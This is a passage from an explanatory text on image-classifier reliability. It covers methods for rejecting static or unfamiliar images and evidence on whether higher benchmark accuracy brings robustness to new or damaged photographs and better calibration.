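|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog that could be either of two breeds | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Unfamiliar animal that resembles a cat | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Static | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.105 |

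Both methods easily reject the static. The extra class ranks the dog as more familiar than the unknown animal. Confidence after outlier exposure is lower for the dog, because it also falls when the classifier gives similar probabilities to two familiar classes. A user who wants to avoid wrong labels, whatever the cause, may prefer this confidence score.

If the extra class contains only uniform noise, the ideal score ranks images by their probability density under the distribution of photographs. A noise class would therefore have the same weakness as the likelihood models described earlier. The network would have learned to separate photographs from noise, which is little evidence that it would reject a black frame or an unknown animal.

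Bitterwolf and colleagues found that adding a reject class performed similarly to outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when both methods used the same training procedure and the same varied outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found classifiers with a reject class less competitive. Differences in training could explain the disagreement, since a trained network may not produce the scores that an ideal network would.

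A more recent comparison favours the extra class. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained networks to classify apple leaves into five conditions, including healthy, and used 1,600 unrelated photographs from ImageNet-O as outliers. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the five per-class accuracies. The other columns give the AUROC on three kinds of image absent from training.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
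|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence as score | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Training on the energy score | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The ordinary network was more confident on most flowers than on most apple leaves, despite its high accuracy. Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound because it had labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy training used the same 1,600 photographs. The comparison is still imperfect because the extra-class network had separate yes-or-no outputs, which helped even without outliers, and started from different weights. Shah's tests didn't include noise. Apple leaves photographed for one collection are also unusually easy to tell apart from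 everything else, so a near-perfect result here doesn't imply the same for 1,000 varied classes.

### Returning several labels or none

Hechtlinger and colleagues built a classifier that can reject static without being trained on outliers. For each class, it tests separately whether the image would be typical of that class. It then returns a set of labels, which may contain several or be empty.

The method starts with the 2,048 features that Xception, another ImageNet network, computes for each image just before its last layer. Training then takes these steps for each class y:

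1. Split the training photographs of the class into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the density p(x|y), which is high where photographs of the class have many of their features in common with x. The estimate places a small bell curve around each photograph's features and averages the curves.
3. Compute the density for every photograph in the second part, and set a threshold t(y) that a share of about 1 − α of them reach.

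For a new image, the classifier returns every class whose density reaches that class's threshold. It should give two labels to a picture that could show either of two breeds, and none to a picture unlike any class. Ordinary class probabilities, which always add up to one, don't distinguish these two cases.

A density is hard to estimate in 2,048 dimensions, but here only the ranking of images matters. As a check, Hechtlinger and colleagues labelled each validation photograph with the class that gave it the highest density. This gave a top-1 accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 79% for Xception itself.

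They then tested 100 images of random noise with α = 0.01, a very lenient setting at which each class accepts about 99% of its own photographs. None of the 1,000 classes accepted any of the noise images. Noise images generated the same way tend to produce nearly identical features, so this is weaker evidence than 100 varied images would provide, but the images were tested separately against every class.

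The classifier also gave no label to any of the 11 Jackson Pollock paintings, most of which had misled Inception-v4. This result is less impressive because the test used α = 0.5, which makes every class reject about half of its own photographs. At α = 0.55, the classifier gave no label to a photograph of a boxing match, a subject outside the 1,000 classes.

When Hechtlinger and colleagues set the classifier to include the right label for 50% of ordinary validation photographs, it returned no label for 25.2%, so the remaining 24.8% must have received only wrong labels. It averaged 2.7 labels per photograph. With a smaller α, the classifier includes the right label more often but also adds wrong ones, so the lenient setting from the noise test would produce much longer lists.

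The extra labels can be strange, because the method assesses each class separately. At α = 0.7, one photograph of a Shetland sheepdog got the labels "Shetland sheepdog", "collie" and "toilet". Keeping the classes separate also lets a user add or remove one without retraining the rest. But the method is slow, because each new image requires 1,000 density calculations.

### What the guarantee covers

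Hechtlinger and colleagues prove that the set of labels contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the density estimates are. The guarantee comes from setting the thresholds on held-out photographs.

If a class has 99 held-back photographs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their densities. When a new photograph of the class comes from the same source, its density is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 5% chance of taking one of the lowest five places and falling below the threshold, so the class accepts the photograph with a probability of 95%. Poor density estimates don't change this probability, but they make other classes more likely to accept the photograph too.

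The argument requires the new image to have a correct label and to come from the same source as the held-back photographs, and static meets neither condition. A classifier that returned all 1,000 labels for every image would satisfy the guarantee but never reject anything. The answers to static were empty because Xception gave the noise images features far from those of every class. The theorem doesn't guarantee that separation, and some of the networks in the previous section gave noise images features that distance-based detectors misclassified as familiar.

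The guarantee also no longer holds for noisy photographs. These have correct labels, but noise can move their features away from those of clean photographs, and the classifier may then return no label for a panda that a person can still recognise. Hechtlinger and colleagues observed a similar failure with a network trained to tell men from women in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with standardised poses. The network's accuracy was 96.3% on new CelebA pictures but 57.7% on more varied pictures from IMDB and Wikipedia. The set-valued version included the right answer about as often as intended on CelebA, where almost all its errors came from giving no answer, but it did worse on the other pictures. Adjusting α could raise its accuracy there well above 57.7%, but only by making it give both answers for many faces.

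An empty answer also doesn't prove that an image is unfamiliar. If the classifier is guaranteed to include the correct label with probability exactly 1 − α, it must omit that label for a share α of each class's photographs, and many of these will get no label.

### Learning when to abstain

Other methods train the classifier to decide when to refuse. *AbstainGNN* (2026) divides them into two groups. Cost-based methods assign a fixed penalty to each refusal. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the classifier should refuse whenever its probability of being right is below 0.8. Coverage-based methods fix the share of inputs that the classifier must answer and choose those it classifies best. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives SelectiveNet (2019) as an example of training a network to classify and reject at the same time.

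Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, included image classifiers trained with Deep Gamblers, which treats classification as betting. The network divides its probability between the classes and an extra option to abstain, and the loss is

−ln[p(correct class) + p(abstain)/o].

The number o sets the payoff for a correct bet relative to keeping the stake. If the network assigns no class a probability above 1/o, its best choice is to put everything on abstaining. With o = 2, it should abstain completely when it assigns no class a probability above 1/2.

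Unlike the "noise" class, this extra option is one the network learns to use from ordinary photographs that are hard to classify. The network is not trained on images of static, so its training does not determine how it responds to them. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which mistakes are likely, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data.

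Detecting misclassified familiar images and detecting unfamiliar images can also require different scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores on networks trained on CIFAR images and Tiny ImageNet. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images. When unfamiliar images were similar to the training data, convolutional networks detected them better with scores based on the gap between the leading classes. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar.

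*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) applies novelty rejection to the predicted class. The classifier first chooses a class, then measures the distance from the image's features to those of the nearest training image in that class. It abstains if less than a share τ of real members of the class would be expected to lie farther away. With τ = 0.01, it should reject about 1% of familiar, correctly labelled images. It rejects a noise image labelled "jellyfish" only if the image's features are far enough from those of real jellyfish.

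## Whether higher benchmark accuracy brings greater reliability

A classifier's benchmark accuracy puts no limit on how it behaves on images unlike those in the test. But among existing classifiers, researchers have found that the more accurate ones usually also do better on new photographs and on most kinds of damaged ones. This correlation is very strong for clean photographs from a new collection, weaker for some kinds of damage, including Gaussian noise on small images, and weaker still for confidence.

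### What a test score guarantees

ImageNet's test photographs include no static, so a classifier's score doesn't depend on how it handles static. A version with an added rule that labels static "jellyfish" with 99.9% confidence would get the same score as a version with a rule that refuses to label it. Training can produce such a pair without added rules, as it did with the two CIFAR-10 networks that had the same test error but very different confidence on noise.

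A standard bound makes the point precise. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, take it as their starting point. If D is the distribution behind the benchmark and D′ is another distribution, then

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d can be the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same set of images. If d is 0.05, a classifier with 78% accuracy on D has between 73% and 83% on D′. If the two distributions have no images in common, d is 1 and any accuracy on D′ is possible.

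Photographs with strong noise are close to that extreme. A simple program can almost always tell them from clean photographs by comparing neighbouring pixels, so d is nearly 1, even though a person sees the same panda in both. Under the bound, a network with 78% accuracy on clean photographs could therefore have any accuracy on noisy ones. To learn more, researchers have to test many networks on both kinds of image and check whether the scores rise together.

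### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for the networks they tested.

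| Network | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Rank on each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large version | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21, 21 |
| Inception V3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23, 24 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64, 64 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

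The linear fit predicts 66.4% for Inception V3, 0.3 points above the measured value. Its slope is greater than 1, so each point gained on the original test brought slightly more than a point on the new one.

That slope counts against overfitting as the explanation for the drop. Researchers had tuned networks on the same validation photographs for years, but if later networks had been fitted to those particular pictures, their gains should have shrunk on new ones, and they grew. Chance can't explain the drop either, since a sample of 10,000 photographs puts accuracy off by about one point at most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

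Inception V3 also beat AlexNet on the new photographs, so choosing it over AlexNet because of the original test would have been correct. But its accuracy fell short of 78%, even though the new photographs came from the same website and went through nearly the same checks. The usual margin of error of about 0.4 points covers only random variation in sampling from one distribution, not a change in how people select the pictures.

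### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

If a new training method raises accuracy on both the original test and a harder one, the network may simply have become better at recognising objects. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the original test),

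where β is the accuracy on the new test that ordinary networks with the same original score typically reach. They give the example of a network that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points and the first only five. With the line for ImageNetV2 as β, the expected scores would be 68.6% and 79.7%. The first network's effective robustness would then be +6.4 points and the second's −3.7.

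Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, including photographs of objects in unusual settings and frames from videos. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test predicted accuracy on the new photographs well, and most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no improvement beyond what standard accuracy predicted.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only thing that helped on several natural tests, and it didn't always work. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points higher than expected, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points lower than expected.

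Adversarially trained networks had a clear advantage by this measure on video. When tested on the worst of several nearly identical frames, they were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than ResNet-50s trained without it, so most users would have been better off with a network that had not been adversarially trained.

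### When a straight line fits

Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that can be predicted from the original scores with a straight-line fit, so a value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Original test | New test | R² |
|---|---|---|
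| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples from several hospitals | Samples from another hospital | 0.40 |

The ImageNet line is based on 219 networks, and the line for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test is based on 1,060. Changing a network's size, or training it for longer or on more photographs of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

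The lines are straightest when each accuracy is replaced by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the bell-curve function from the earlier argument about distances to errors. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line has to appear. Images belong to one of two classes, and each class forms a round cloud of points with standard deviation σ in every direction. The clouds are centred on μ and −μ. A classifier takes a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights θ, and answers according to its sign. Its accuracy is

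Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Now let the new test multiply the distance between the centres by α, multiply the spread by γ and push the centres a little in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the push hardly matters. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy).

If the spread doubles and nothing else changes, the slope is one half. A classifier with 90% accuracy then falls to 74%, and one with 99% falls to 88%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

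Under this model, the line should fail if the random push is related to the weights, so an attacker who knows the network can break the pattern. The line should also fail if the spread doesn't change by the same proportion in every direction.

### Why Gaussian noise fits badly

Gaussian noise violates the condition on the spread. Photographs vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Independent noise adds the same variance in every direction, so its variance is much larger than that of the photographs in the directions where they vary little.

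Suppose one classifier relies on a coarse feature, with class averages of +2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Another relies on a fine feature, with averages of +0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. On a test without added noise, both have an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, so that test could not distinguish them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each feature raises the coarse feature's standard deviation to 1.04 and the fine feature's to 0.32. The first classifier's accuracy then falls only to 97.2%, but the second's falls to about 74%.

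Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, so that it varied most where the photographs do. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence that the mismatch in variation causes most of the scatter.

The link may be stronger for Inception V3 than the CIFAR-10 figure suggests. Miller and colleagues found that scores on every kind of damage followed a straight line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, though they couldn't explain the difference.

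### Passing a test with fine detail

Fine detail can give a classifier a lot of information about ordinary photographs, which suggests that the example of the fine feature could apply to real networks. Researchers have trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after an extreme filter had removed everything except the finest detail. These pictures look plain grey to a person unless the remaining structure is amplified, but the networks labelled half of them correctly in a test with 1,000 classes.

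Noise destroys fine detail first. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 0.14. For the average of an 8×8 block, it is only 0.0125, because the random values largely cancel. A network that recognises a panda by the texture of its fur may therefore lose almost all the information it uses, while one that relies on the large black and white areas loses little.

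The test photographs contain the same fine detail as the training photographs, so a network can raise its benchmark accuracy by using that detail. When researchers argued about the filtered pictures in 2019, many regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear in better networks, perhaps because their decision boundaries would lie further from the photographs. Others held that adversarial examples exploit patterns that look meaningless but help to predict the label. They welcomed the result with the filtered pictures as support, and accepted that sensitivity to noise could have the same source. If it does, a network can become more accurate by learning more such patterns without becoming less sensitive to noise.

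The filtered pictures show only that networks can use fine detail when they have nothing else, not how much ordinary networks rely on it. Measurements of which patterns disturb networks suggest that they do rely on it. Researchers added regular wave patterns to test images, one at a time. Ordinary networks tolerated broad waves but made many more errors with medium and fine ones. Adversarial training reduced the errors with medium and fine waves but increased those with broad waves, so the networks came to depend on broad patterns instead of finer ones.

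### Equal scores, different behaviour

A close correlation over a wide range of scores is little help in comparing models whose scores are nearly equal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance events in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images. The copies of each network had almost the same benchmark accuracy. The table gives their mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The damaged photographs are from the highest severity of ImageNet-C.

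| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50s varied 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If their scores on the pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the worst model scored about 14% and the best about 25%. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones, and doing well on one kind of damage did little to predict doing well on another.

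D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the benchmark but behave differently on other data. Which one it produces is more or less a matter of chance. They found underspecification in a classifier of eye photographs based on Inception-v4. Two networks trained this way had nearly identical calibration for the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration for a fifth.

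These results don't contradict the straight lines. On every kind of damage, the average BiT was 12 to 42 points more accurate than the average ResNet-50, a much larger gap than the differences between copies of either network. Benchmark accuracy can therefore help predict which of two networks will be more accurate on damaged images when one scores 76% and the other 86%, but it is almost useless when they differ by half a point.

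Networks with equal scores can differ much more if their training differed in more than the seed. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet networks. One was accuracy on ImageNet-C as a share of the network's accuracy on clean photographs. The table's accuracy on damaged photographs is this share multiplied by the clean accuracy. The calibration error combines two measures of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

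| Network | Clean photographs | Damaged photographs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 39% | 0.0021 |
| CLIP, large version | 76% | 58% | 0.0110 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 85% | 66% | 0.0130 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87% | 69% | 0.0023 |
| EVA02-B | 88% | 71% | 0.0039 |

Robustness to damage has improved along with benchmark accuracy. From ResNet-50 to EVA02-B, clean accuracy rose by 12 points and accuracy on damaged photographs rose by 32. But CLIP has the same clean accuracy as ResNet-50 and is 19 points more accurate on damaged photographs, so the gains in robustness don't come from clean accuracy alone. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and Hesse and colleagues found that larger training sets improved most of the properties they measured.

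Some training methods had the opposite effect. A recipe with 600 passes through the training photographs barely changed the average accuracy of 19 networks (80%, compared with 79%), but their accuracy on damaged photographs fell from half of their accuracy on undamaged ones to 6% of it. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training fitted the networks too closely to the usual photographs. A fall this steep needs independent confirmation, since a mismatch in how a program resizes or rescales its test images could also cause it.

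EVA02-B does best in the table but still mislabels more than a quarter of the damaged photographs. Whether that is reliable enough depends on the use. Similarly, the length of task an AI agent can handle depends on the success rate required. METR, an organisation that tests agents, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half of the time. For an 80% success rate, the tasks have to be much shorter, so an agent that can do hour-long tasks by the first standard may be unfit for them by the second.

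### Cases in which the correlation reverses

A classifier can gain benchmark accuracy by relying on a feature that is misleading elsewhere. Suppose the background indicates the right class in 95% of a benchmark's animal photographs but in only 5% of photographs from a new place, while the animal's shape indicates it in 85% of both. A classifier that uses only the background would be 95% accurate on the benchmark and 5% accurate in the new place, while one that uses only the shape would be 85% accurate on both. Choosing by benchmark accuracy would therefore select the classifier that is much less accurate in the new place.

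In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found milder versions of this in real data. They used the tissue samples that had given Miller and colleagues trouble. On these samples, the accuracy of networks that scored 95% on familiar hospitals ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Teney and colleagues took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one.

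Scores on the familiar hospitals differed little, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of scores. Among these versions, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one rose together up to a point, beyond which higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals came with lower accuracy on the new one. With ordinary training methods, four of five other datasets also had reversals, to different extents.

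Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled their networks in one plot and kept only those trained for ten passes. The remaining networks had similar scores on the familiar hospitals but very different scores on the new one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add a theoretical reason to expect more such cases. They show that noisy data and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct label, can together be enough to make the correlation negative. They also prove a lower limit on a linear classifier's error on the new data.

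Reversals matter most to developers, who often save many versions of a network during training and keep the one with the highest test score. That version's accuracy on other images may already have started to fall. Published ImageNet networks differ in accuracy much more than these saved versions do, and the evidence mostly favours the more accurate network.

### Accuracy and calibration

A network can label more photographs correctly and still give misleading confidences. Researchers usually measure how misleading they are with the expected calibration error. They group the test photographs by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If half of the photographs have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the other half have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.70, the error is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075.

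*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Swin and a vision transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while the vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with a calibration error of 0.038. The newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

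This became an advantage on unfamiliar photographs. From the original test to ImageNetV2, the newer networks' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' error rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C, the newer networks' calibration also improved as the damage to the images became more severe.

Damage to images usually lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence on clean photographs, and 66% accuracy and 65% mean confidence on damaged ones. The gap shrinks from nine points to one without the network detecting the damage, because its underconfidence on clean photographs offsets the overconfidence that damage adds.

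This also explains why correcting the confidences can make calibration worse on damaged photographs. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But if a correction raises the invented network's confidence by nine points on all photographs, that confidence becomes accurate on clean photographs and eight points too high on damaged ones. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, whose calibration error at the highest severity was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

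The larger comparison does not clearly support either side. Hesse and colleagues report that calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, but they don't list accuracy among the properties statistically significantly linked to it. In their results above, ResNet-50 ties with CLIP for the lowest accuracy but has the lowest calibration error. How a network was trained seems to matter more. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k nearly halved the calibration error of both convolutional networks and transformers, while networks that classify by matching images to text had a much higher error than ordinary ones.

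None of these tests includes pure noise, so a network could be perfectly calibrated on photographs and have any confidence on static.

### Accuracy and the rejection of unfamiliar images

There is less evidence on rejection. Hesse and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the result depends on the detection method as well as the network. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold rejected far more of the unfamiliar photographs with a pretrained ConvNeXt than with ResNet-50, which gives some support to the idea that stronger networks reject more.

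A plausible reason is that a network that separates the known classes better gives higher confidence to familiar photographs, so the threshold can be stricter. That doesn't help if the network is also confident on the unfamiliar image, as BiT was on much of the noise. Among the models that answer in text, Cambrian was less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL but better at recognising that no option fitted. High accuracy may make rejection easier, but a user still has to test rejection separately.

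### Whether noise is a fair test

One can object that testing a classifier on static is irrelevant because hardly anyone asks one to label static. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that many papers proposed defenses against tiny changes to images without naming a realistic attacker who would be limited to such changes. They asked for at least one convincing scenario for each set of rules about what an attacker may do.

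A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose a service labels ten million photographs a year with 78% accuracy, and one image in a million is static. It would make about 2.2 million errors on photographs and at most ten on static. Raising accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 10,000 errors. In addition, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial damage was at most weakly predictive of robustness to new photographs.

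The usual reply is that noise is an easy minimum test, because a program can generate it in seconds, nobody has to label it, and the right response is never in doubt. If a classifier is 99% confident on static, users can't rely on low confidence to identify images that show nothing. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that error on held-out data doesn't necessarily reveal how a system fails, which is an argument for testing it on other data.

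The calculation also assumes that static arrives one image at a time. A faulty camera that sends 30 frames of static a second produces 108,000 in an hour, and a classifier may give nearly all of them the same label. If a system acts on those labels without a person watching, this is the kind of realistic scenario that Gilmer and colleagues ask for.

A failure on noise images can be informative, but a pass is weaker evidence of reliability than the reply suggests. Testing a network on many images from one noise recipe is close to repeating a single test. Developers can train a network to pass that test, and a detector that rejects static may still accept a black frame. Some failures are also unimportant, since a confident answer to static changes little if a person checks each label or the program ignores confidence.

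The objection is much weaker for noisy photographs, because cameras do produce them and users want the right labels. The difficulty is matching the noise, since Inception V3's gains from noise training largely vanished when the test pictures were JPEG files. Testing on pictures from the camera that will be used avoids this problem. By labelling 400 of them by hand, a user can estimate an accuracy of around 78% to within about four points, much less than the 12 points Inception V3 lost on ImageNetV2.
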